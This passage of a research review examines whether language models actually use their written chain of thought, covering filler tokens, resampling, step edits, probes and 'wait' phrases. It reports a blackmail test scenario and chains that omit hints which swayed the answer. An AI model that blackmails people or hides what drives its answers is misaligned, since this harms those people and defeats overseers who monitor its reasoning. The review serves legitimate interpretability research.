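Filler before the question did not help, so longer text alone can't explain these gains. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved from 31% to 46% on the equations when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning.

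With ten dots, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4% in one middle layer, while the dots received 13%. The prompt contained five worked examples, so ten more tokens are far too few to cause such a drop just by spreading attention over more text. But heads that attend to the nearest text would also shift from the question to the dots, whether or not the dots contained anything useful.

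The researchers therefore copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. After the copy, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second question, and the model actually gave that answer in 13% of pairs. The dots were identical in both questions, so the hidden states at those positions must have carried information about the question they came from. For pairs of facts, copying only the 12 positions where the researchers could read out the first fact produced 93% of the effect.

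In the equation task, tracing the intermediate values showed that, with dots, they appeared across the layers in roughly the same order as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is a visual comparison on one task, but it fits the theoretical result that filler adds parallel computation but not sequential steps.

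Other tests of filler have found smaller effects or none. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study of how well frontier models answer without written reasoning, added up to 1,000 counting tokens across a range of benchmarks and found practically no effect. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that padding prompts with full stops did not help seven models, including DeepSeek V3.

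Differences in tasks and prompts may explain much of this disagreement. Brauer and colleagues chose problems with a few clear intermediate values and showed the model examples with filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the gain depended on the kind of filler, the task and the worked examples. In one multiplication test with a baseline accuracy of 90.6%, filler made of Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

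The model did well with no chain at all, so the filler itself must have caused this collapse, perhaps by prompting the model to continue the list. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found a similar problem with special padding tokens. Using more than 64 of them severely harmed the performance of three of the four models, although other fillers raised accuracy by up to 12 points, and smaller models tended to gain most. Text far outside a model's usual input can therefore make its answers worse for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

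Repeating the whole prompt helps more consistently. Leviathan and colleagues found that it produced significant gains in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, with no significant losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. The second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can take the question into account as it processes each name.

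Repeating the question does not always help. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering tests. *Think Fast* found that one extra copy of the question gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models a modest gain, but that using more copies, up to 50, gave no further improvement. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt made little difference when models wrote out their reasoning. They note that reasoning models often restate the question anyway.

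### Which sentences matter

Replacing the whole chain can't show which parts of it a model uses. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to identify those parts. They studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

Their first method is resampling. The researchers return to the point just before a sentence S and let the model write 100 new continuations. They keep those in which the new sentence means something different from S, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that include S. If p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with S in place, and p′(a) is the share with a different sentence, the importance of S is

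importance(S) = Σ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all the answers, and the result is 0 if replacing S leaves their distribution unchanged. Suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time with S and 50% without it, and its wrong answer is always the same. The importance of S is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

Calculations seemed most important under truncation, where the researchers interrupted the chain and forced an answer, but sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more under resampling, where they let the model continue. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have little importance under resampling, because the model would do it anyway once it had a plan.

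In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was initially leading to 20, but the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply from there. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

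The second method identifies attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads. They measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Sentences that involved planning, reconsidering or checking received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. However, the researchers acknowledge as a confound that a sentence's position in the chain also affects how much attention it receives.

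The third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. In the binary problem, it linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later discovery that 19 and 20 conflicted, and then to the explanation of the error. Blocking attention is artificial, though, because the model is never trained with a sentence blocked in this way.

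The methods agree more on types of sentence than on individual sentences. Resampling and receiver heads both pick out sentences that plan or reconsider, but across individual sentences their rank correlation was only 0.22. Resampling and blocked attention had a correlation of 0.20 for pairs of sentences, or 0.34 for pairs close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but the correlations are too low for one method to replace another.

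### When an edit changes the mechanism

A model may process an altered step differently from the original. If so, the test measures how the model handles errors rather than how it normally uses its chain of thought. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) found evidence of this difference in processing in three-digit addition.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and 256 reasoning chains in a standard format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the chain gives 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a number in the chain, such as replacing "511 + 30" with "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 next. The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step.

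Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise. Kang and colleagues conclude that when it gave the original sum, it had already determined its answer independently of the chain. This doesn't follow, because a model that ignores an altered number may be relying on another part of the chain. Here the chain still contained the terms of the last addition, 541 + 5. In the earlier example, the correct 511 appears just before the altered 611.

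When the model could keep writing after an edit, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it, as it did in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled chains. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, for instance by inventing an extra step that made the altered number fit.

To see how the model avoided the altered number, the researchers patched in that number's hidden states at different layers for the second addition. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly changed the model's answer to fit the altered number, but earlier or later patches left the original answer unchanged. By the time of a late patch, other positions have probably already read the original number. Kang and colleagues suggest that after an early patch, the model can still detect the inconsistency and switch to another route.

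The researchers froze attention to test whether the altered number changed where the model attended. When the model set its own attention weights, it followed the altered number in the second addition 21.1% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when the researchers imposed attention weights from unaltered chains for other sums. As a control, they imposed weights from other altered chains, which gave 14.7%. Freezing attention therefore doesn't raise the figure by itself, and the altered number must have changed where the model attended.

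This could happen without anything like suspicion, because a mismatch between a number and the one before it can change the attention weights automatically. Either way, the result suggests that the model normally relies on this written step far more than the simple edit implied. The researchers chose the second addition for these tests, and the pattern was weaker in most of the other steps where it appeared.

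### Edits the model could have written itself

One reply to this objection is to use text that the model might plausibly have produced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared such edits with text from other sources in a test scenario where models can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts into the chain. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context, changed the rate of blackmail very little. They then sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and chose ones with the intended meaning. Some kinds of these sentences eliminated blackmail.

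The immediate effects differed less. Foreign sentences changed the plan in the next few lines in 62% to 65% of cases, compared with 67% for the model's own sentences. The model may therefore have followed foreign sentences briefly before returning to its original plan. Its own sentences may also have contained more than the foreign ones, for example by expressing doubt and rejecting blackmail in the same sentence.

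Resampling has an advantage over editing because the continuations share the same hidden states up to the point where they split, and only the random choice of tokens decides which sentence comes next, as in a randomised experiment. However, it can test only sentences the model is reasonably likely to write. If a model almost never writes "17 + 26 = 44", resampling will not produce enough examples of that error.

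Resampling a sentence may not keep its idea out of the chain, because the model can express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on blackmail, while planning sentences had a larger effect. Without repeated resampling, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

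They also moved reasoning text from prompts with a hint to prompts without one. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer and the model's chain of thought never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model each question without the hint, followed by the opening sentences of that chain. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. Since the hint was gone, only the text could have caused this, so a model can depend on its chain even when the chain omits what originally influenced it.

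### What each replacement can show

A changed answer is usually more informative than an unchanged one, but only if the replacement did not disrupt the model in some other way.

| Replacement | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | The model needed more steps or more computation | It did not need the missing steps, but may still have used them |
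| Put filler in its place | The content mattered, or the filler disrupted the model | The model did not need the written content, but may have computed at the filler |
| Paraphrase it | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase changed the meaning | The model did not need the exact wording |
| Alter one step | The model used the step, if the new answer follows from the error | It may have corrected the error or read the value elsewhere |
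| Resample one sentence | The choice of sentence affected the answer | Other sentences may lead to the same answer |
| Block attention to one sentence | Later text depended on it, or the block disrupted the model | Later sentences may already repeat its content |

The clearest evidence that a model uses its reasoning text is an answer that follows exactly from an altered step, since disruption alone would rarely produce that answer. The addition experiments show why we can't conclude from an unchanged answer that the model ignores that step in an unaltered chain.

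## When the answer forms inside the model

Altering a written step tests whether the final answer depends on the chain of thought, but not when the model could first have given that answer. On an easy question, the answer might be available before the model writes anything. Researchers look for these early answers by trying to predict the model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought.

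In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of telling when the answer forms inside the model. They call a chain performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Goodfire, the company where most of them work, adds in a web summary of the same title that the word doesn't imply deception. Training rewards these models mainly for correct answers, so nothing pushes them to state an answer early.

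### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

The first method is a probe that predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct. Because the answer may be readable at only a few positions in the chain, the probe classifies a weighted average of the hidden states across positions. The probe learns these weights itself, so they don't measure what the model's own attention heads attend to.

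The researchers tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall. The best probe, which combined information from multiple positions, predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain, compared with 32% for a probe that read one position at a time.

A probe this flexible might compute some answers itself. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels and found that it predicted the model's answers no better than chance. But a probe trained on random labels can't learn to predict those answers, however powerful it is, so this control doesn't rule out the possibility that the original probe computed some of them.

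The second method, the forced answer, doesn't need a trained probe. The researchers cut the chain short, insert the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. This is essentially the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used. It shows what the model can answer if interrupted, but the model also computes while processing the inserted text, so the answer may not have existed before the interruption.

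The third method uses another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict the final answer from the question and the unfinished chain. This monitor is instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leans towards an option. It therefore measures when the text reveals a preference. A reader allowed to solve the questions could often predict the answers to easy ones much sooner.

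### How quickly the text catches up

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the chain, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved more nearly together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this contrast by comparing how steeply accuracy rises for the probe and for the monitor:

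slope gap = |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

They smooth each accuracy curve, calculate the difference in slope at every 5% of the chain, and average the results. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 75% at the start to 95% at the end, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 92%. If position runs from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.20 and 0.62, so the slope gap is 0.42, which is how much the monitor catches up with the probe.

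| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions is still about half the gap on easy ones.

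A slope gap near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap would also be zero if the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout, with the text lagging far behind. Even on GPQA-Diamond, the final answer was probably somewhat predictable when DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning, although Boppana and colleagues describe all three methods as starting near chance. The probe and the forced answer were both wrong at that point for only 40% of the questions, whereas two independent guesses among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time.

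The researchers also trained their probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining them, which could make answers to hard questions look less readable than they are. Further training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference, but 19 is very few. Forced answers are better evidence against this problem, because they involve no training and gave a similar contrast.

Smaller models needed more of the chain of thought to form an answer. Boppana and colleagues tested four models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, still well below DeepSeek-R1's 88%. Some of this difference may come from the probes, because their training failed at many layers of the two larger models.

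They also tested stopping the chain as soon as the probe was confident. With a 95% confidence threshold, stopping early saved 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and the probe's answers kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy. Goodfire reports a 68% saving at the same threshold, with nearly the same accuracy. By either figure, most of the text on these questions did little for accuracy. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that a model didn't need its chain for easy science questions.

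### Backtracking and sudden realisations

If the rest of a chain is performative once the model has an early answer, phrases such as "wait" might be performative too. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark inflection points, the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, these made up 215 of 522 responses.

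For DeepSeek-R1, these steadily confident responses had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract overstates this difference when it says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The reported rates imply that roughly 85% of DeepSeek-R1's inflection points fell outside the steadily confident group, but so did roughly 70% of all its steps. A response outside this group might also be uncertain throughout, without any large shift.

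If inflection points express changes of belief, they should also occur close to those changes within a response. The researchers looked for places where the probability of the leading answer shifted by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next, and for inflection points within ten steps of those shifts. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of the time otherwise.

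Neither pattern held on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-OSS showed the opposite tendency. In some comparisons, its inflection points also seemed to come before shifts, and changing the window or threshold altered the results considerably. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship. The difference between whole responses might reflect difficulty, since a hard question can both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more phrases like "let me reconsider". Observation alone can't settle this, so other researchers have tried steering models towards backtracking.

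### A readable answer may not be a decision

One of the paper's examples shows that a probe's prediction can change even after reaching high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a short piece of Python 3 code prints. At first the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. Stopping the reasoning there would have produced the wrong answer. At step 38, the chain of thought considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

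Even if a probe can read the answer from start to finish, that stored answer may play no part in the final choice. A model could have a good first guess, work through the problem without using it, and arrive at the same option. The probe would be right throughout, although the final answer came from the written steps. Something like this happened in Dai and Fan's object-swapping experiment, where the model had a stored answer but worked it out again from the text.

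The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with its target, later layers may not use the information, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of unused information. On trials where a model named the wrong one of about 50 candidate values, a linear probe could read the correct value from its final layer 74% of the time.

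In other cases, the model does seem to use the information. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction the probe had found reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so their results show that answers can be read early but not that the model relies on them.

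### The next word or the final answer

A probe that predicts the final answer may also be detecting only the next word, not a decision. Just before a model writes "Paris", its hidden state has to favour that word, so a probe could predict Paris as the final answer even if the model hasn't yet decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated next-word prediction from decision by examining moments when a model was about to name a candidate that it would later reject.

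One study used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and took the hidden state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, before the chain had named the right one. It trained one probe on these states to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

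A probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first named it in the conclusion. One token before, the probe was right 86% of the time.

Han and colleagues found the reverse on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the same pattern could have undermined *Reasoning Theater*. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU and, like Boppana and colleagues, used probes that pooled the whole chain so far. At positions where the next letter mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer scored 63 points above a baseline of always guessing the most common letter, compared with 23 for the next letter. Even before the chain had referred to any option, the final-answer probe scored 40 points above the baseline.

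The same experiment is a better test of whether such a probe solves questions itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself should have favored the correct answers.

So the objection about the next word doesn't seem to explain early answers on MMLU, at least for this model. It's unclear why the puzzles gave the opposite result, because the model, task, positions and probe all differed. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes failed to train. In another test, they used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the chain, their probe predicted the answer 29% of the time, barely better than the 27% they would have got by always guessing the most common letter.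 That probe pooled only 64 tokens, so it may have missed information from earlier in the text.

They also tested what the hidden states cause. In the puzzles, they copied the state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. Qwen3.5-4B then named the candidate whose state had been copied in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the copying. The researchers describe this test as exploratory, but it illustrates how a hidden state can determine the next words without affecting the final answer.

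Multiple choice makes early prediction easier. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of being right before it has worked out the answer, and a probe only needs to detect a slight preference for one letter. A task with more possible answers and steps the model has to calculate is a harder test.

### Arithmetic answers that appear along the way

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They used three worked examples to show the models how to write the chain of thought. For the problem above, the chain repeats the equations, states B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6. Every value is a single digit, and the models solved nearly all of the problems.

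The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer. No sum appeared in both the training and test problems, so a probe couldn't learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5 and supply the answer itself. They counted a value as present from the first position where any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the value of B was readable at most 50.5% of the time before the chain began, and the value of A at most 17.9%. During the chain, both rose to at least 97%. B first passed the threshold in the equation where the model writes "B = 5", and A in the equation where it writes "A = 6". Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, followed the same order. A variable that the model didn't need for the answer was never readable more than 44% of the time.

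In the preprint of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) concluded that models solve simple one-step subproblems before the chain of thought begins and leave only the multi-step calculations to the chain. In the published version, they concluded that models do every necessary calculation during the chain, including the one-step sums.

The newer conclusion may be slightly too strong for these sums. Before the chain, probe accuracy across the nine models ranged from 29% to 67% for B but was often just under 18% for A, probably the score a probe would get by always predicting the most common digit. Some information about B was therefore present early, though not enough to pass the 90% threshold. A model of this size can almost certainly add 2 and 3 in one pass, but the worked examples showed a separate step for each sum, so it may not have needed to do the addition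 while reading the question.

Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Kudo and colleagues also tested which hidden states the answer depends on. They replayed the chain and patched in hidden states from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching parts of the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, whereas patching the question had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the latest equations, such as the one that had just stated a value the model needed. For Qwen2.5-7B, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question barely affected the model's next "B = 5", even though B could be partly decoded from the hidden states there.

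However, replaying the chain makes this result more likely. When the researchers patched the question, the text still contained "A = 1 + 5", so the model could work out 6 without using the question. The experiment therefore shows that the model takes its answer from the chain once the chain exists. It doesn't test how the question shaped the chain, which Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

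The two studies are compatible if when the answer forms depends on the task. Recalling a fact may take one pass through the model, so the chain of thought that follows adds little. When one sum depends on another, the model may not compute the second until the first result is written. But the studies also differ in their models, probes and answer formats, and the arithmetic chains followed a fixed template, so task difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference in timing.

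### A sudden drop in uncertainty

Neither study asks how certain the model would be if it had to answer freely at each step. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this with forced answers that were not limited to four letters. After each step they had the model write an answer and calculated its answer entropy:

H = −(1/m) Σⱼ Σᵤ Pⱼ(u) ln Pⱼ(u)

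Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, and Pⱼ(u) is the probability of token u at the answer's jth position. Unlike attention entropy, answer entropy measures how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is 0 if the model is certain of every token. Dividing by m makes long answers look more certain. If a model gives two first digits a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 for a one-token answer, but 0.14 if four predictable tokens follow.

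Xu and colleagues studied three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. They describe a long period of high entropy followed by an abrupt drop. The drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52% to 56% on hard ones. In their plot for Qwen3-4B, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. Evidently, entropy could also drop when the model's answer was wrong.

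The averaged curve exaggerates how abrupt the change is, because Xu and colleagues aligned the chains at their sharpest drop before averaging. If entropy in every chain usually fell by 0.05 per step but once, by chance, fell by 0.2, this alignment would produce a steep drop in the average even if no chain had two distinct phases. They also plot individual chains, which is the right kind of evidence, but a stronger test would check whether a single jump fits each chain better than a steady decline.

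*Reasoning Theater* has the opposite problem because it averages responses without aligning them. If ten chains each jumped from 25% to 100% certainty at a different point, their average would climb in ten steps of 7.5 percentage points. The gradual rise in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond could therefore come from the model settling on its answer suddenly, at a different point in each response.

Xu and colleagues found that chains often continued for more than 30% of their length after the correct answer had emerged. To cut this text, they built a detector that adds up evidence of low entropy across steps and stops the chain once the total is high enough. On two years of AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, the detector cut token use by about a tenth and lowered average accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. The reduction in tokens was much smaller than on MMLU-Redux, as we would expect if models reach answers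 to hard problems later.

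## Whether "wait" and "let me check" express an internal state

Reasoning models often keep working after reaching a correct answer, and many of these extra steps begin with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Two main accounts have been given for why models write these phrases. On the *signal account*, an internal variable such as low confidence causes both the phrase and the revision that follows. On the *habit account*, the model has learned a style in which "wait" often follows a result, and any benefit comes from the extra text that the phrase prompts.

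The two accounts make different predictions for a model that has written "17 + 26 = 44". If the signal account is right, raising the model's confidence should make it less likely to check the sum, even though the mistake is still in the text. If the habit account is right, raising the model's confidence should make no difference, and "wait" should help just as much when a researcher inserts it as when the model writes it.

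Both accounts allow for revision, so seeing a model revise its work doesn't show which is right. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often use "metacognition" for any case in which a model reflects on its output and changes it. The signal account also claims that phrases like "wait" express an internal state.

### Probes for correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a signal of correctness in six open reasoning models. They split each chain of thought into pieces, starting a new piece at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and judged whether it was right. The researchers trained a probe to predict this judgement from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

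For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. In most of the 24 combinations of model and test, the probe's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by less than 10 percentage points on average.

The signal seems partly specific to the task. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles still ranked math answers fairly well (0.74 to 0.81), but its probabilities were off by 17 to 31 points.

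The probe may also partly detect how hard a problem is. Researchers could check this by testing whether the probe separates right from wrong answers to the same problem, but Zhang and colleagues mainly compare results across models and datasets.

They also report that the probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. Its accuracy on MATH was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at the end. About 77% of this model's answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. AUROC is the better measure here because guessing the more common outcome doesn't raise it.

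If the model uses this signal, it should start another attempt mainly when the signal is low. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by stopping each chain once the probe's estimate passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, they used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. With 0.85, they used 24% fewer, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the models encode correctness but don't use this information efficiently.

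Their counts allow a rough estimate of how often the model tries again after right and wrong answers. The 8B model gave 3,380 answers while working on 491 MATH problems. If its last answer to each problem was right about 89% of the time, in line with its overall accuracy, it continued after roughly 83% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. Another attempt was more likely after an error, but the model usually continued either way. Some of the difference could again come from difficulty, because hard problems tend to have both more wrong answers and longer chains.

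In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared measures that need no trained probe, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with a separate grading model's ratings of each reasoning step. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measures correlated significantly with the ratings on GSM8K, but the correlation dropped sharply on harder problems, where checking would be most useful.

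### Steering a model to backtrack

Researchers have to change a model's hidden states to find out what makes it write "wait". In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction in the hidden states for backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning to try another, and one for expressing uncertainty. On 50 new tasks, adding either direction made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

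They computed the backtracking direction from sentences in which the model was already backtracking, so it might simply encode words like "wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, addressed this by using hidden states from before the backtracking began. GPT-4o marked the backtracking in 300 chains from the same distilled Llama 8B model, and the researchers computed

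v = (mean hidden state shortly before backtracking) − (mean hidden state over all the chains)

The most effective vectors came from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. Ward and colleagues then repeated the calculation using the hidden states of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read the same chains. The base model has had no training in reasoning.

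The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and adding the reasoning model's own vector had a similar effect. Adding either vector to the base model did not make it backtrack. Reasoning training therefore seems to have connected a direction the base model already had to a new behaviour.

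Several controls support this result. Steering with the model's average hidden state, its own hidden state scaled up, or vectors for deduction and problem setup had much less effect. When the researchers converted the base model's vector directly into token scores, it didn't raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it must work through later layers.

Random noise, another control, did make "wait" somewhat more common, although the text seemed to remain coherent. On the signal account, the model might be detecting a disturbance in its processing. But "wait" might also just be a word the model defaults to when its next word is less certain. Ward and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

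The base model didn't write the chains, so what it represents just before a backtrack need not be about its own work. It might represent that a step looks doubtful or that a change of approach would fit next, as it could for any text it reads. The reasoning model may have learned to write "wait" in response to such an assessment. The assessment would then be an internal cause of the phrase, but this wouldn't yet be evidence that the model monitors itself.

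The direction also predicts backtracking poorly, since it was present in much of the text where the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent where it did. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several triggers. They studied only one reasoning model. Their main measure counts the words "wait" and "hmm", so it can't show whether steering improved the model's revisions.

A model can check its work without representing its confidence. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in its base model and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. Verifying an answer in Countdown only requires comparing the number just written with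 the target in the question, so the heads may perform a real check, but of the text rather than the model's own processing.

### Inserting or banning the phrase

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that training on as few as 800 examples could instil or suppress expressions of doubt. They call these expressions a "learnable linguistic habit", but also report that a minimal doubt cue was enough to rescue failed attempts. The small amount of training needed also fits the signal account. The base model in Ward and colleagues' experiment already had a usable direction, so a few hundred examples might teach a model to put an existing signal into words.

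*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) extended a model's reasoning by appending "Wait". *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) reports that this can improve performance. Because researchers added the word, the model's low confidence can't have caused it, so any benefit must come from the word or from the reasoning that follows it. Separating these two effects requires a comparison with other text inserted at the same point. The improvement also doesn't explain why models write "wait" unprompted.

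Lee and colleagues ran such comparisons on eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They return to one point in a chain, generate eight continuations with a phrase and eight without it, and compute

ΔV = V(with the phrase) − V(without it)

where V is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If three of eight succeed with the phrase and one of eight without it, ΔV is 0.25. They also measure answer entropy, here the spread of final answers over the continuations.

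One experiment used 13,400 places where a model had written one of nine words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". At each place, the researchers compared letting the model continue after the word with having it continue from just before the word with all nine words banned. Even small models used these words often, but the words improved accuracy more in larger models. They helped most when the model's answers were still uncertain and at least one continuation could reach the correct answer. In these cases, answer entropy fell.

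This comparison probably overstates the effect of a single "wait", because the ban lasts for the rest of the text and so removes every later check that uses these words, as well as ordinary uses of "might" and "seems". A fairer test would ban the word only at the point where the model wrote it.

The other experiment inserted text into incorrect chains at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length. The researchers added a doubt cue such as "Wait, let me double-check", a relevant hint written by another model, a hint for an unrelated problem, or nothing. At points where all eight continuations without an insertion had failed, unrelated hints helped little, doubt cues helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more.

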